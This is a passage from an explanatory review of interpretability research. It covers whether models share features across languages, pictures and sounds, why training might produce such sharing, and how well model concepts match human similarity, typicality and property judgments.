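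DeSTA2.5-Audio may rely less on shared neurons because it receives a written transcript of any speech, which reveals the language. The transcript can't explain its weak results for animal sounds, which almost never produce one. DeSTA2.5-Audio is also the only one of the three models whose language model stayed frozen during training on audio, so perhaps training the language model further helps it connect sounds with its existing text features. But its language model also comes from a different family, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

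### Different components for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues found much less sharing when they compared how models perform the same task on pictures and on text. They used three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) and five tasks. In the counting task, for example, they gave the model either a picture of several objects or a written list of them, then asked how many were bananas. The other tasks involved arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

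For each task and modality, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that could do most of the work. They kept the activity of those components and replaced the activity of all the others with what it had been on a prompt with a different answer. They then calculated

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one. D_full is its value in the intact model, D_circuit is its value when only the chosen components keep their activity, and D_none is its value when none do. If these were 5, 4.2 and 1, the faithfulness would be (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8. The researchers chose the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the picture circuits contained 15%.

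On average, only 18% of the components were common to both circuits, after a correction for the overlap expected by chance. The researchers also divided each circuit into three stages and tested whether the version from one modality could replace the version from the other:

| Stage | Overlap | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the picture or its written equivalent | close to 0 | No |
| Reading the question | 12% | Yes |
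| Producing the answer | 38% | Yes |

For the last two stages, the swaps are better evidence than the overlap percentages. Different components of the model can do the same job, so a small overlap there doesn't mean the model has a special way of answering questions about pictures. The cut-off for including a component could also make two similar circuits look different, much as pruning reduced the overlap between Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs for opposites in three languages.

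At the first stage, the swaps failed completely. Putting in the components from the other modality was no better than putting in random ones.

The models were less accurate on pictures than on text, and Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the image tokens became similar to text too late to be useful. To test this, they ran a model on a picture, recorded the image tokens' activations in a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts about people and landmarks to 17.8 points for Pixtral on the mood of a scene.

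The second run also gives the model more computation, which could improve accuracy by itself. When the researchers did something similar with text, the improvement was smaller in about 79% of cases. That supports their explanation, but accuracy on text started higher and had less room to improve. They also reported the best of the many pairs of layers they tried, which probably makes the average improvement look somewhat larger than if they had chosen a pair in advance.

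*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a much higher overlap, but between two related models doing multi-step reasoning rather than between one model's responses to the same content in two modalities. A text-only mathematics model and a vision-language model, both from the Qwen2.5 family, shared 4,703 of 6,312 important neurons, or 74.5%. The vision-language model received its geometry problems partly as text, so much of the overlap could come from reading problems and writing solutions, the stages at which Nikankin and colleagues found that components were interchangeable.

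### Dictionaries that split by modality

CLIP-style models have separate encoders for pictures and captions, and no language model that receives image tokens. Goh and colleagues studied only neurons in the image encoder. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of both encoders can show whether the same feature is active for both a picture of a dog and a caption about one.

Pictures and text often don't share features in vision–language models. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) that dictionaries for these models tend to split into features for pictures and features for captions. This is puzzling because the models are built to match pictures with captions.

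Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the method is partly responsible. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. One might have a single feature for dogs, while another might have separate features for dogs in pictures and dogs in captions. Ordinary autoencoder training does not particularly favor the dictionary with the single feature.

To favour shared features where they exist, the researchers assume that a shared concept should have the same "energy", or average squared activity, in both modalities. They call this the Iso-Energy assumption. Suppose a dog feature is active at a strength of 2 on one picture in ten. Its energy for pictures is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, and if the feature is shared, its energy for captions should also be about 0.4. A feature that responds only to pictures of dogs would have an energy of 0.4 for pictures and 0 for captions. The researchers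 build the assumption into training with a small reward for using the same features for a picture and its caption.

The reward could create shared features that the model doesn't have, so the researchers tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. When shared concepts pointed in the same direction in both modalities, the new method matched the true features' activity with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for ordinary training, though 0.52 is still far from full recovery. When the concepts pointed in different directions, both methods scored about 0.82, so the reward did no harm where the assumption of a shared direction was false.

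They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million outputs from each of six models, including two sizes of CLIP. One of their measures is the amount of similarity between pictures and captions that comes from shared features, divided by the amount that comes from single-modality features. In the smaller CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 with ordinary training to 4.23 with the new method. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. But the ratio was already above 1 in four of the six models with ordinary training, so most of the similarity can come from shared features even when a dictionary splits many concepts by modality.

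The new training directly rewards shared activity, so some increase in this ratio is expected. A better test is to remove the features for a single modality and see whether the model can still match pictures with captions. In five of the six models, this hardly changed how often the model retrieved the right match. The exception was the smaller CLIP model, where the researchers' measure of the loss was 0.125, compared with 0.021 or less in the others. Some of the removed features represented things with no counterpart in the other modality, such as badly cropped pictures.

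These results describe the dictionaries' reconstructions, which captured between 74% and 89% of the variance in the models' outputs. The researchers also leave open whether models that generate text have the same structure. Training makes a CLIP-style model's image and text outputs similar at the end of the network, whereas a language model receives image tokens at its first layer and isn't directly trained to make them resemble words.

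### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different stages. Rajaram, Yang, Venhoff and their colleagues all found that image tokens share features with text in the middle or later layers. Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens became more similar to text with depth, which is consistent with the separate components they identified at the first stage. Sharing at the answer stage is less surprising, because a model that counts bananas has to produce the same number whether it received a picture or a list.

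The studies also count different things. A neuron that recognises a pictured horse and one that responds to the word "horse" could both add to the same direction in the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues' method would count them as two components, while a dictionary trained on the residual stream could show a single feature. Their failed swaps don't rule out a shared feature, since the neuron for the word couldn't replace the neuron for the picture even if both had the same effect on later layers.

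Their other evidence for late convergence is the cosine similarity between whole lists of activations, but Lin and colleagues found that this measure can miss sharing in a few neurons. Image tokens could therefore share some directions with text in earlier layers than the measure suggests. This objection applies less to Venhoff and colleagues' comparison of feature descriptions with pictures. That comparison also suggested convergence in the later layers, but it used a language model that had never been trained on pictures.

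Changes derived from text altered what models recognised in sound, but not what LLaVA-NeXT described in pictures. Differences in method could explain this conflict. For sound, Lin and colleagues changed only neurons already found to be distinctive for a label in both modalities, at every layer where these occurred. For pictures, Rajaram and colleagues added a whole text vector at one layer, including any parts unrelated to the category. The audio models also chose from a few fixed answers, which are probably easier to change than a free description. Applying Lin and colleagues' method to image tokens, one layer at a time, would show whether pictures and text share neurons early enough for the model to use them to interpret the picture.

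## Why would training produce features shared across languages and media?

Models often share features across languages and media, although a model could do its job with separate features for "small" and "petit", or for horses in photographs and horses in text. Researchers have offered four explanations. The training objective may reward sharing, sharing may save capacity, models may route every kind of input through a common hub, or models may become similar because their data describe the same world. More than one of these could be right, but they lead to different predictions about where sharing should appear.

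### What the training objective rewards

The simplest explanation for CLIP's neurons is its training objective. Learning to match pictures with captions pushes the image encoder to represent whatever captions describe, which Goh and colleagues called "inverse grounding". If this is right, image models trained with captions should resemble language models more than other image models do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that they did, even when the language models had learned only from text. The resemblance shrank when the caption-trained models were fine-tuned on ImageNet's fixed categories.

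A language model is trained only to predict tokens, and nothing in its objective directly compares "small" with "petit". Pages that contain a sentence and its translation may indirectly reward connecting the two languages, since this makes the second sentence easier to predict. But a model could do that by learning pairs of words, without a shared feature. Models such as LLaVA fall between CLIP and text-only models. They learn to write text about pictures, but their training doesn't explicitly reward similar representations of a picture and its caption, as Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. Training objectives therefore explain CLIP's neurons well, but not why Claude 3.5 Haiku finds opposites in French and Chinese with the same features.

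### Saving capacity

Suppose a model has to learn 1,000 facts and answer questions about them in 20 languages. If it stores each fact separately in each language, it needs 20,000 associations. If its early layers turn the words of every language into shared features, it needs only 1,000, plus the steps that convert each language to and from those features. If this explanation is right, a model should share features for what languages have in common and keep separate features for what only some of them need. Consistent with this, Harrasse and colleagues found that circuits for words like "the" remained largely specific to one language.

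Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested what a model needs to connect two languages. They trained small eight-layer models to fill in hidden words in English and one other language, using text that did not pair sentences with their translations. They then trained each model further on a task in English only and tested it in the other language. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

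Contrary to what many researchers had thought, the connection depends little on strings that have the same meaning in both languages, such as "DNA" and "Paris". When Wu, Conneau and colleagues added a language label to every word, so that the two vocabularies had nothing in common, average accuracy fell by only about one point. It also fell by only 1.4 points when they replaced the non-English Wikipedia text with general web pages, so the two languages don't need to cover closely matching material.

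Giving each language its own layers made a much larger difference:

| What the two languages shared | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers and the vocabulary | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| All layers, but no vocabulary | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| The vocabulary and the top five layers | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| The vocabulary and the top two layers | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Only the top two layers | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

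When a model's two languages shared only the top two layers, accuracy fell almost to chance for Russian and Chinese, but not for French. Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that when both languages pass through the same weights, a model can save capacity by aligning text with similar meanings.

These results show that shared weights matter, but they are weaker evidence that limited capacity is the reason. Separate layers give each language more capacity, but they also prevent the two languages from using the same weights in those layers. Either change could explain the drop. A more direct test would keep every layer shared and vary only the model's width.

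Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in Haiku than in a smaller model. If limited capacity were the only reason for sharing, the smaller model should share more. The capacity argument can still explain the result, because a small model may be unable to learn the more abstract features, while a large one still has far more to learn than it has room for. But since the argument could explain either result, the comparison gives it little support.

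In another experiment in the 2019 paper, the researchers trained a separate model on each of English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, then looked for a rotation that would align one model's activations with another's. A rotation learned from 10,000 translated sentences matched other sentences with their translations surprisingly well, especially in closely related languages. The models shared no weights, so they couldn't have saved capacity by resembling one another. Saving capacity might explain why a single model uses the same directions for two languages, but the languages seem to produce similar arrangements even in separate models.

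### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues borrowed the term "semantic hub" from a theory in neuroscience. In that theory, separate regions of the brain process sights, sounds and other kinds of input, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines their meanings. The researchers propose that the middle layers of a language model have a similar role. They tested their predictions that inputs with the same meaning would have more similar activations than unrelated inputs, and that the logit lens would favour words from the language that dominated the training data.

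For languages, they compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. Translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama models processed Chinese, the logit lens favoured English, but when Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, processed English, it favoured Chinese in the middle layers. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, neither language was clearly favoured, but translations still had similar representations. This agrees with Harrasse and colleagues' result that a shared space can form without English, and suggests that the bias towards one language comes from the training data.

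The other tests covered less familiar kinds of "translation":

- Arithmetic: "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, so the similarity doesn't depend only on matching each numeral with its name.
- Code: after a comma in a Python list, the middle layers favoured the word "and" over the token that actually came next.
- Formal notation: a sentence about Eleanor selling Evelyn a cake was closer to a correct logical description of the sale than to one with the two names swapped. BLOOM did little better than chance on this.
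- Pictures and sounds: photographs were closer to their own captions than to others in LLaVA and another model, Chameleon, and recordings were closer to their own labels in SALMONN, an audio-language model.

Similar activations could still have no effect on the answer, so the researchers also intervened. They steered Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese writing towards a positive or negative tone by adding the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad". The English words worked about as well as their equivalents in the language of the text. In three other experiments, they counted how often an intervention based on English words produced the intended output:

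| Input | Intervention | Intended output | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum such as "4=1+" | Shift from "three" to "two" | "2+1" instead of "3" | Over 90% |
| A Python call to "range" with one argument | Shift from "end" to "start" | The same call with two arguments | 67% |
| A picture of two colours | Replace one colour with the word for a third | The new colour and the unchanged one | Over 80% |

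They also shifted SALMONN's activations for animal sounds towards the name of a different animal. Shifting a mammal's sound towards a non-mammal's name made the model more likely to call the sound non-mammalian, and shifting a non-mammal's sound towards a mammal's name made it more likely to call the sound mammalian.

The arithmetic result is the most convincing. The shift from "three" to "two" contained no instruction to add one, so the model must have used the new number in its calculation to get the sum right. The colour result is less informative because the researchers replaced the picture's activations in every layer from a chosen point onwards. Chameleon could evidently use a word's vector in place of part of a picture, but its own representation of the colour may not normally resemble that vector. The colour result still contrasts with Rajaram and colleagues' failure to steer LLaVA-NeXT's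 descriptions of pictures using text. This might be because Chameleon learned from pictures and text together, whereas LLaVA-NeXT started from a language model and added an image encoder.

The hub hypothesis describes how a model organises its work but not why training leads to that organisation. To explain why, Wu, Yu and colleagues return to the efficient use of capacity. Their similarity tests also compare whole lists of activations, without identifying the individual features responsible for the similarity.

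### Models of the same world

Huh and colleagues propose that networks converge because their data come from the same reality. A photograph of a dog on a leash and a sentence about one are different records of the same kind of event. On this view, as models improve, they all approach the same statistical model of the events behind the records. The proposal is called the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which correspond to the training data.

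Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised learner that decides whether two observations occurred close together. The best representation for this task makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%. They occur together 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 50 times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. If sentences mentioned dogs and leashes at the same rates, a learner that received only text would arrive at the same number.

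The argument requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either, but real data don't meet this requirement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect such differences to limit how similar two models can become.

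They also suggest three reasons why larger and more capable models should be more alike. The more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are also better able to reach the best available representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Their prediction about size is therefore clearer than the capacity argument's, though it mainly concerns similarity between models rather than the sharing of features within one.

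### How the nearest-neighbour score works

Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models by using captioned pictures and checking which items each model places close together. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of picture a in the image model are pictures b, c and d, while the nearest neighbours of caption a in the language model are captions b, d and e. The two sets share b and d, so the score for a is 2/3. The overall score is the average over all the items. It depends only on which items are neighbours, so the two models can represent items with lists of numbers of different lengths, and their distances needn't match.

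Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and took the highest score from any pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with the image models. The highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. This is well above the 0.01 or so expected from random neighbours, but far below the maximum of 1. They leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the models.

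### Tests on larger collections

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with many more possible neighbours. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may have the same neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car photographed from the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

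For one image model and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 on 1,024 image-text pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection. With a fixed number of neighbours, pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. So the score can detect fine-grained agreement, and there is much less of it between pictures and text.

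In tests on ImageNet photographs with generated captions, image and language models largely agreed on which categories resemble one another. But their agreement on how to rank all the similarities between items was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between image models. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

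The trend for more capable language models to align more closely with image models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the more recent ones did not follow the original trend when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on the measures of language prediction that Huh and colleagues had used. Each comparison used the same image model, which could limit the scores, but four sizes of that model gave the same result.

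### Which part of the arrangement converges?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which large models can appear alike by accident. Some measures rise with the length of a model's activation lists even when two models are unrelated. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers, so the best pair is more likely to score well by chance. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, found a threshold that such mismatched data rarely exceeded, and calculated

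corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with negative results set to zero. An observed score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2 would give 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all items rather than only near neighbours. CKA's correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances or the overall arrangement. They named this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student.

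*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because CKA covers the whole collection and also depends on distances. Its alternative test links all the items in each model using the shortest possible set of connections, then counts the links that both models share. This overlap also rose with capability, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links had to agree too.

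The latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), finds problems with several of these conclusions. About 88% of the links that the models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score. The fall on larger collections is at least partly due to scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller distance than ten out of 1,024. Gröger and colleagues' correction can also remove a real trend. The threshold for CKA rises with the number of dimensions a model uses, and choosing the best pair of layers before applying the correction can penalise larger models too heavily. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with size into a strongly negative one. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend stayed positive.

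Whether the overall arrangement converges therefore remains uncertain. The evidence is better for broad neighbourhoods, such as cars near other cars, than for finer distinctions between pictures and text. That still makes shared features for broad subjects plausible, and could explain why a simple linear map can connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model.

### Similar arrangements with different features

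Two models can arrange items identically even if none of their neurons match. Suppose one model has a neuron for dogs and a neuron for cats, so it represents a dog as (1, 0) and a cat as (0, 1). A second model has the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees, so a dog is (0.71, 0.71) and a cat is (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is 1.41 in both models, and every item has the same neighbours. But the second model has no separate neuron for either animal. Its first neuron is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and its second responds equally to both.

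Models are more likely to share directions than neurons, because a rotation maps the dog direction in one model to a direction in the other. But the overall arrangement of representations doesn't determine which directions count as features. Sparse autoencoders choose them by assuming that only a few features are active at once. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes this additional assumption from those used to compare overall arrangements. Real models also match only approximately, so their features could differ even more.

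Evidence for shared features has to come from comparing the features themselves. Huh and colleagues cite work by Amil Dravid and others on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of image models. This is direct evidence of shared units, but only among image models. The interventions on Haiku's antonym features provide a different kind of direct evidence, because they tested the same features in several languages within one model.

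Similarity scores also can't determine what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the "disjunction problem" in philosophy. If something responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, it might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and make no mistakes. Two models that respond the same way agree under either description. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) therefore accepts that models have similar structures but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

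### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Models could become more like each other without becoming more like people, because many learn from overlapping internet data and have similar designs, so they may learn the same shortcuts. For example, two image models might each represent huskies as similar to wolves because both animals are often photographed in snow. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, so some convergence on human-like representations could come from the researchers' choices rather than from the world.

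*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tested how well vision and language models capture properties that people associate with objects, such as the sweet smell of a rose. The stronger models' results were highly correlated, including between models trained on pictures and models trained on text. But the test measured whether a simple classifier could extract each property, not whether the models gave it the same importance as people do. The paper also cites a comparison by Mahner and others, which found that people and vision models shared some core dimensions, but that people relied more on meaning, while the models relied more on visual cues and on many dimensions that people could not interpret.

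## Do these features group things the way people do?

Models can agree with one another and still group things differently from people. Researchers therefore need human judgments to test the matching claim, that a labelled feature picks out the same things as the human concept it is named after. Psychologists collect these judgments by asking people to pick the odd one out of three objects, rate how similar two things are on a numerical scale, judge how good an example of a category something is, or list an object's properties, such as "has wheels" or "tastes sweet".

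Researchers can ask a model the same questions they ask people or infer its answers from its activations, and the two methods can give different results. The conclusion can also depend on whether a study compares the overall arrangement of objects or individual features, since a model could resemble people overall while few of its features match a human concept.

### The odd one out

In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), online workers considered three objects from a set of 1,854 and chose the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but milk may go with wine if wine is the third object.

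The researchers then give each object a short list of weights, none of them negative, and adjust the weights until they predict people's choices. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability of pairing objects i and j, which leaves k as the odd one out, is

P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose the weights stand for food, drink and furniture, and that tomato is (1.5, 0, 0), milk is (1.5, 1, 0), table is (0, 0, 2) and wine is (1, 2, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2.25 with each other and 0 with table, so table is the odd one out with a probability of 83%. If wine replaces table, milk and wine become the most similar pair, at 3.5, and tomato is the odd one out with a probability of 70%. Researchers name the dimensions only after the method has found them, by looking at the objects with the highest weights, much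 as they label dictionary features.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using pictures. Each model made 4.7 million choices, the same number as in an existing human dataset. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 already found for people.

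Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in all three sets. Only people's choices produced dimensions for white, red and black, or for tubular and grid-like shapes, while only the models' choices produced dimensions for livestock, headwear and vegetables, the last perhaps because people treat vegetables simply as food. Unsurprisingly, ChatGPT-3.5, which saw no pictures, lacked the colour dimensions. Gemini had some dimensions for colour and shape, but Du and colleagues found such features less pronounced in the models than in people.

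The correlations of 0.71 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Gemini that Du and colleagues report are easy to misread. They show how well the dimensions fit each model's own choices, not how well the model agrees with people. For two open models, the researchers did compare the similarities among 48 objects with human ones:

| Model | Correlation with people, using the model's choices | Correlation with people, using its activations |
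|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Qwen2-VL's choices resembled people's much more than its activations did. The model might reach human-like answers using features that are arranged differently, so its answers alone don't establish that its features are human-like. The measure might instead be at fault, since it compares whole lists of activations, which can hide agreement in a few important neurons.

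A model's answers can also depend on how researchers ask. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three tasks and measured how much of the variation in human similarities each set of model answers explained:

| Model's task | Human property lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking lists of properties | 89% | 78% | 89% |
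| Choosing the odd one out | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating pairs for similarity | 32% | 14% | 51% |

If all the model's answers came from one set of features, the results should not vary this much. The model may use different features for different questions, or it may be bad at expressing similarity as a number. Newer models might be more consistent, but this variation is a reason not to treat any single task as a direct measure of a model's concepts.

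### Comparing one dimension at a time

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, came closer to testing single features. They studied VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For 20 million sets of three pictures, they used the activations of its next-to-last layer to find the two most similar pictures and counted the third as the network's odd one out. They then used the same method to fit dimensions to these choices and to people's choices, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. A weighted sum of the layer's activations predicted each of the network's dimensions well, so each dimension is close to a direction in that layer.

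The overall human and network arrangements had a correlation of 0.55. When the researchers matched each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, the best pairs reached 0.80 and the rest declined gradually. The moderate overall correlation therefore reflected some close matches and many poor ones.

Even the close matches had faults. Standard checks had supported the labels of the network's dimensions. For example, pictures generated to score highly on a dimension fitted its label. But the network's animal dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. These false positives were strong, whereas unrelated text activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature only weakly. The network may have learned that cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, which would help it classify pictures but isn't part of what people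 mean by "animal".

Two raters judged the dimensions without knowing which came from people, and their ratings showed that people rely more on meaning and networks more on appearance. Other networks, including CLIP, had the same bias towards appearance, although CLIP's was smaller. Training with captions seems to reduce the difference but not remove it.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that models share are also the ones that people recognise. The researchers described each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions. Each dimension was a list of weights for the same 22,248 pictures, so they could match it with its counterpart in every other model and average the similarity to measure how widely it was shared. Online raters then looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059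 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by kind of object, or by both kind and appearance.

Models with more of the widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better. This is some of the best evidence that models that agree more with each other also agree more with people. However, the raters saw only the top pictures, so a dimension that also responds to cages can look like an animal dimension. The less widely shared dimensions contributed about as much as the widely shared ones to how a model arranged the pictures, so they can't be dismissed as noise.

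Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with human judgments, while its training data and objective had much more. The models matched human judgments well for food and animals, but not for objects related to royalty or sport. A linear transformation of a model's activations, learned from one set of human judgments, also improved agreement with two other sets. The models apparently had much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people.

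Agreement could also depend on how fine a distinction the task requires. A model might separate dogs from trucks as people do but differ from them on which two dogs are most alike. To test this, Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, collected odd-one-out choices for coarse distinctions, fine distinctions and the boundaries between classes. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) continues this work, with the aim of making models more human-like. If that succeeds, it would show that human judgments can shape a model's arrangement, but it wouldn't show that ordinary training produces a human-like one.

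### Robins, penguins and typicality

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reflect both the categories and these differences within them. The study used 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments published between 1973 and 1978, and tested more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters.

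To test the categories, they used an algorithm to divide each model's representations into as many groups as people had used. They compared these groups with people's using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which again suggests that size isn't the main factor.

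The typicality test ranked items by the cosine similarity between each item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared that ranking with people's. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and BERT's was among the highest at 0.38. The layers that best separated categories matched people's typicality rankings less well than the input layer did, so later layers do not simply add the missing detail.

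The models therefore agreed with people much more about which things belong in a category than about which are good examples of it. A bird feature could have the same fault if it were active on all birds but no stronger on robins than on penguins. But Shani and colleagues did not test single features. The similarity they measured between "robin" and "bird" depends on everything the model represents about the two words, including how people use them in sentences. A better test of the matching claim would be to find a bird feature in a middle layer and compare its activity on different birds with people's ratings of how typical those birds are.

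Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people but lose nuance. Their measure is the sum of how much information a grouping preserves about individual items and how spread out the items are within each group. A lower total counts as more efficient, and the models' groups had lower totals than the human categories. However, the spread is a distance between a model's own representations, and the algorithm that forms the model's groups chooses them to keep this distance small. The human categories were not chosen this way, so the comparison is weak evidence about how people's minds store concepts.

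### Properties and bodily experience

Researchers can use property lists to test which parts of a concept a model represents. The lists have gaps because people mention only what comes to mind. In one standard collection, people said that tigers have teeth but didn't mention that cats do. Oneata and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to complete the lists for 278 properties and 1,854 objects, which increased the number of things that "taste good" from 28 to 335. The completed lists included 94 to 100% of the human answers for the ten properties the researchers checked, but most of the added answers are GPT-4o's predictions of what people would say.

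They then trained a simple classifier to detect each property from a model's activations. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the classifier detects it) and recall (how often the classifier detects the property when it is present), minus the score expected by chance. SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, scored 50.1, and Gemma, a language model that learned only from text, scored 49.8. Swin-V2, which learned from pictures without captions or labels, scored 47.0. An untrained version of SigLIP scored 15.4.

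These scores are less informative about taste than they appear, because nearly everything that tastes sweet is food, so a classifier could score well by detecting food in general. All the trained models did better on properties that mostly belong to one broad category. A model could also support a good classifier for "is dangerous" without having a feature that matches the concept of danger.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a sense such as smell, or by moving a part of the body such as the torso.

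People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared each model with individual people and those people with one another. On scales not directly about the senses or movement, the model was not detectably less similar to a person than another person was in 16 of 28 comparisons. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The models usually failed on the senses and movement even though the standard is lenient, since a model that gave the average of everyone's ratings would often agree with one person better than another person does.

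GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. It was trained on pictures as well as text, but it also differed from the other models in other ways. More generally, Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training agreed better with people on vision-related scales.

Text carries some information about the senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs in six sensory datasets. The ratings correlated with people's in all six and reproduced well-known arrangements such as the colour wheel. Because this agreement is in overall geometry and was measured from the models' answers, it doesn't show whether any one feature responds to the range of colours that people call "red".

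### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are a useful test because psychologists have long studied how they relate to one another, and because a feature for fear should affect behaviour, while a feature for cups need not. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines emotion features in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

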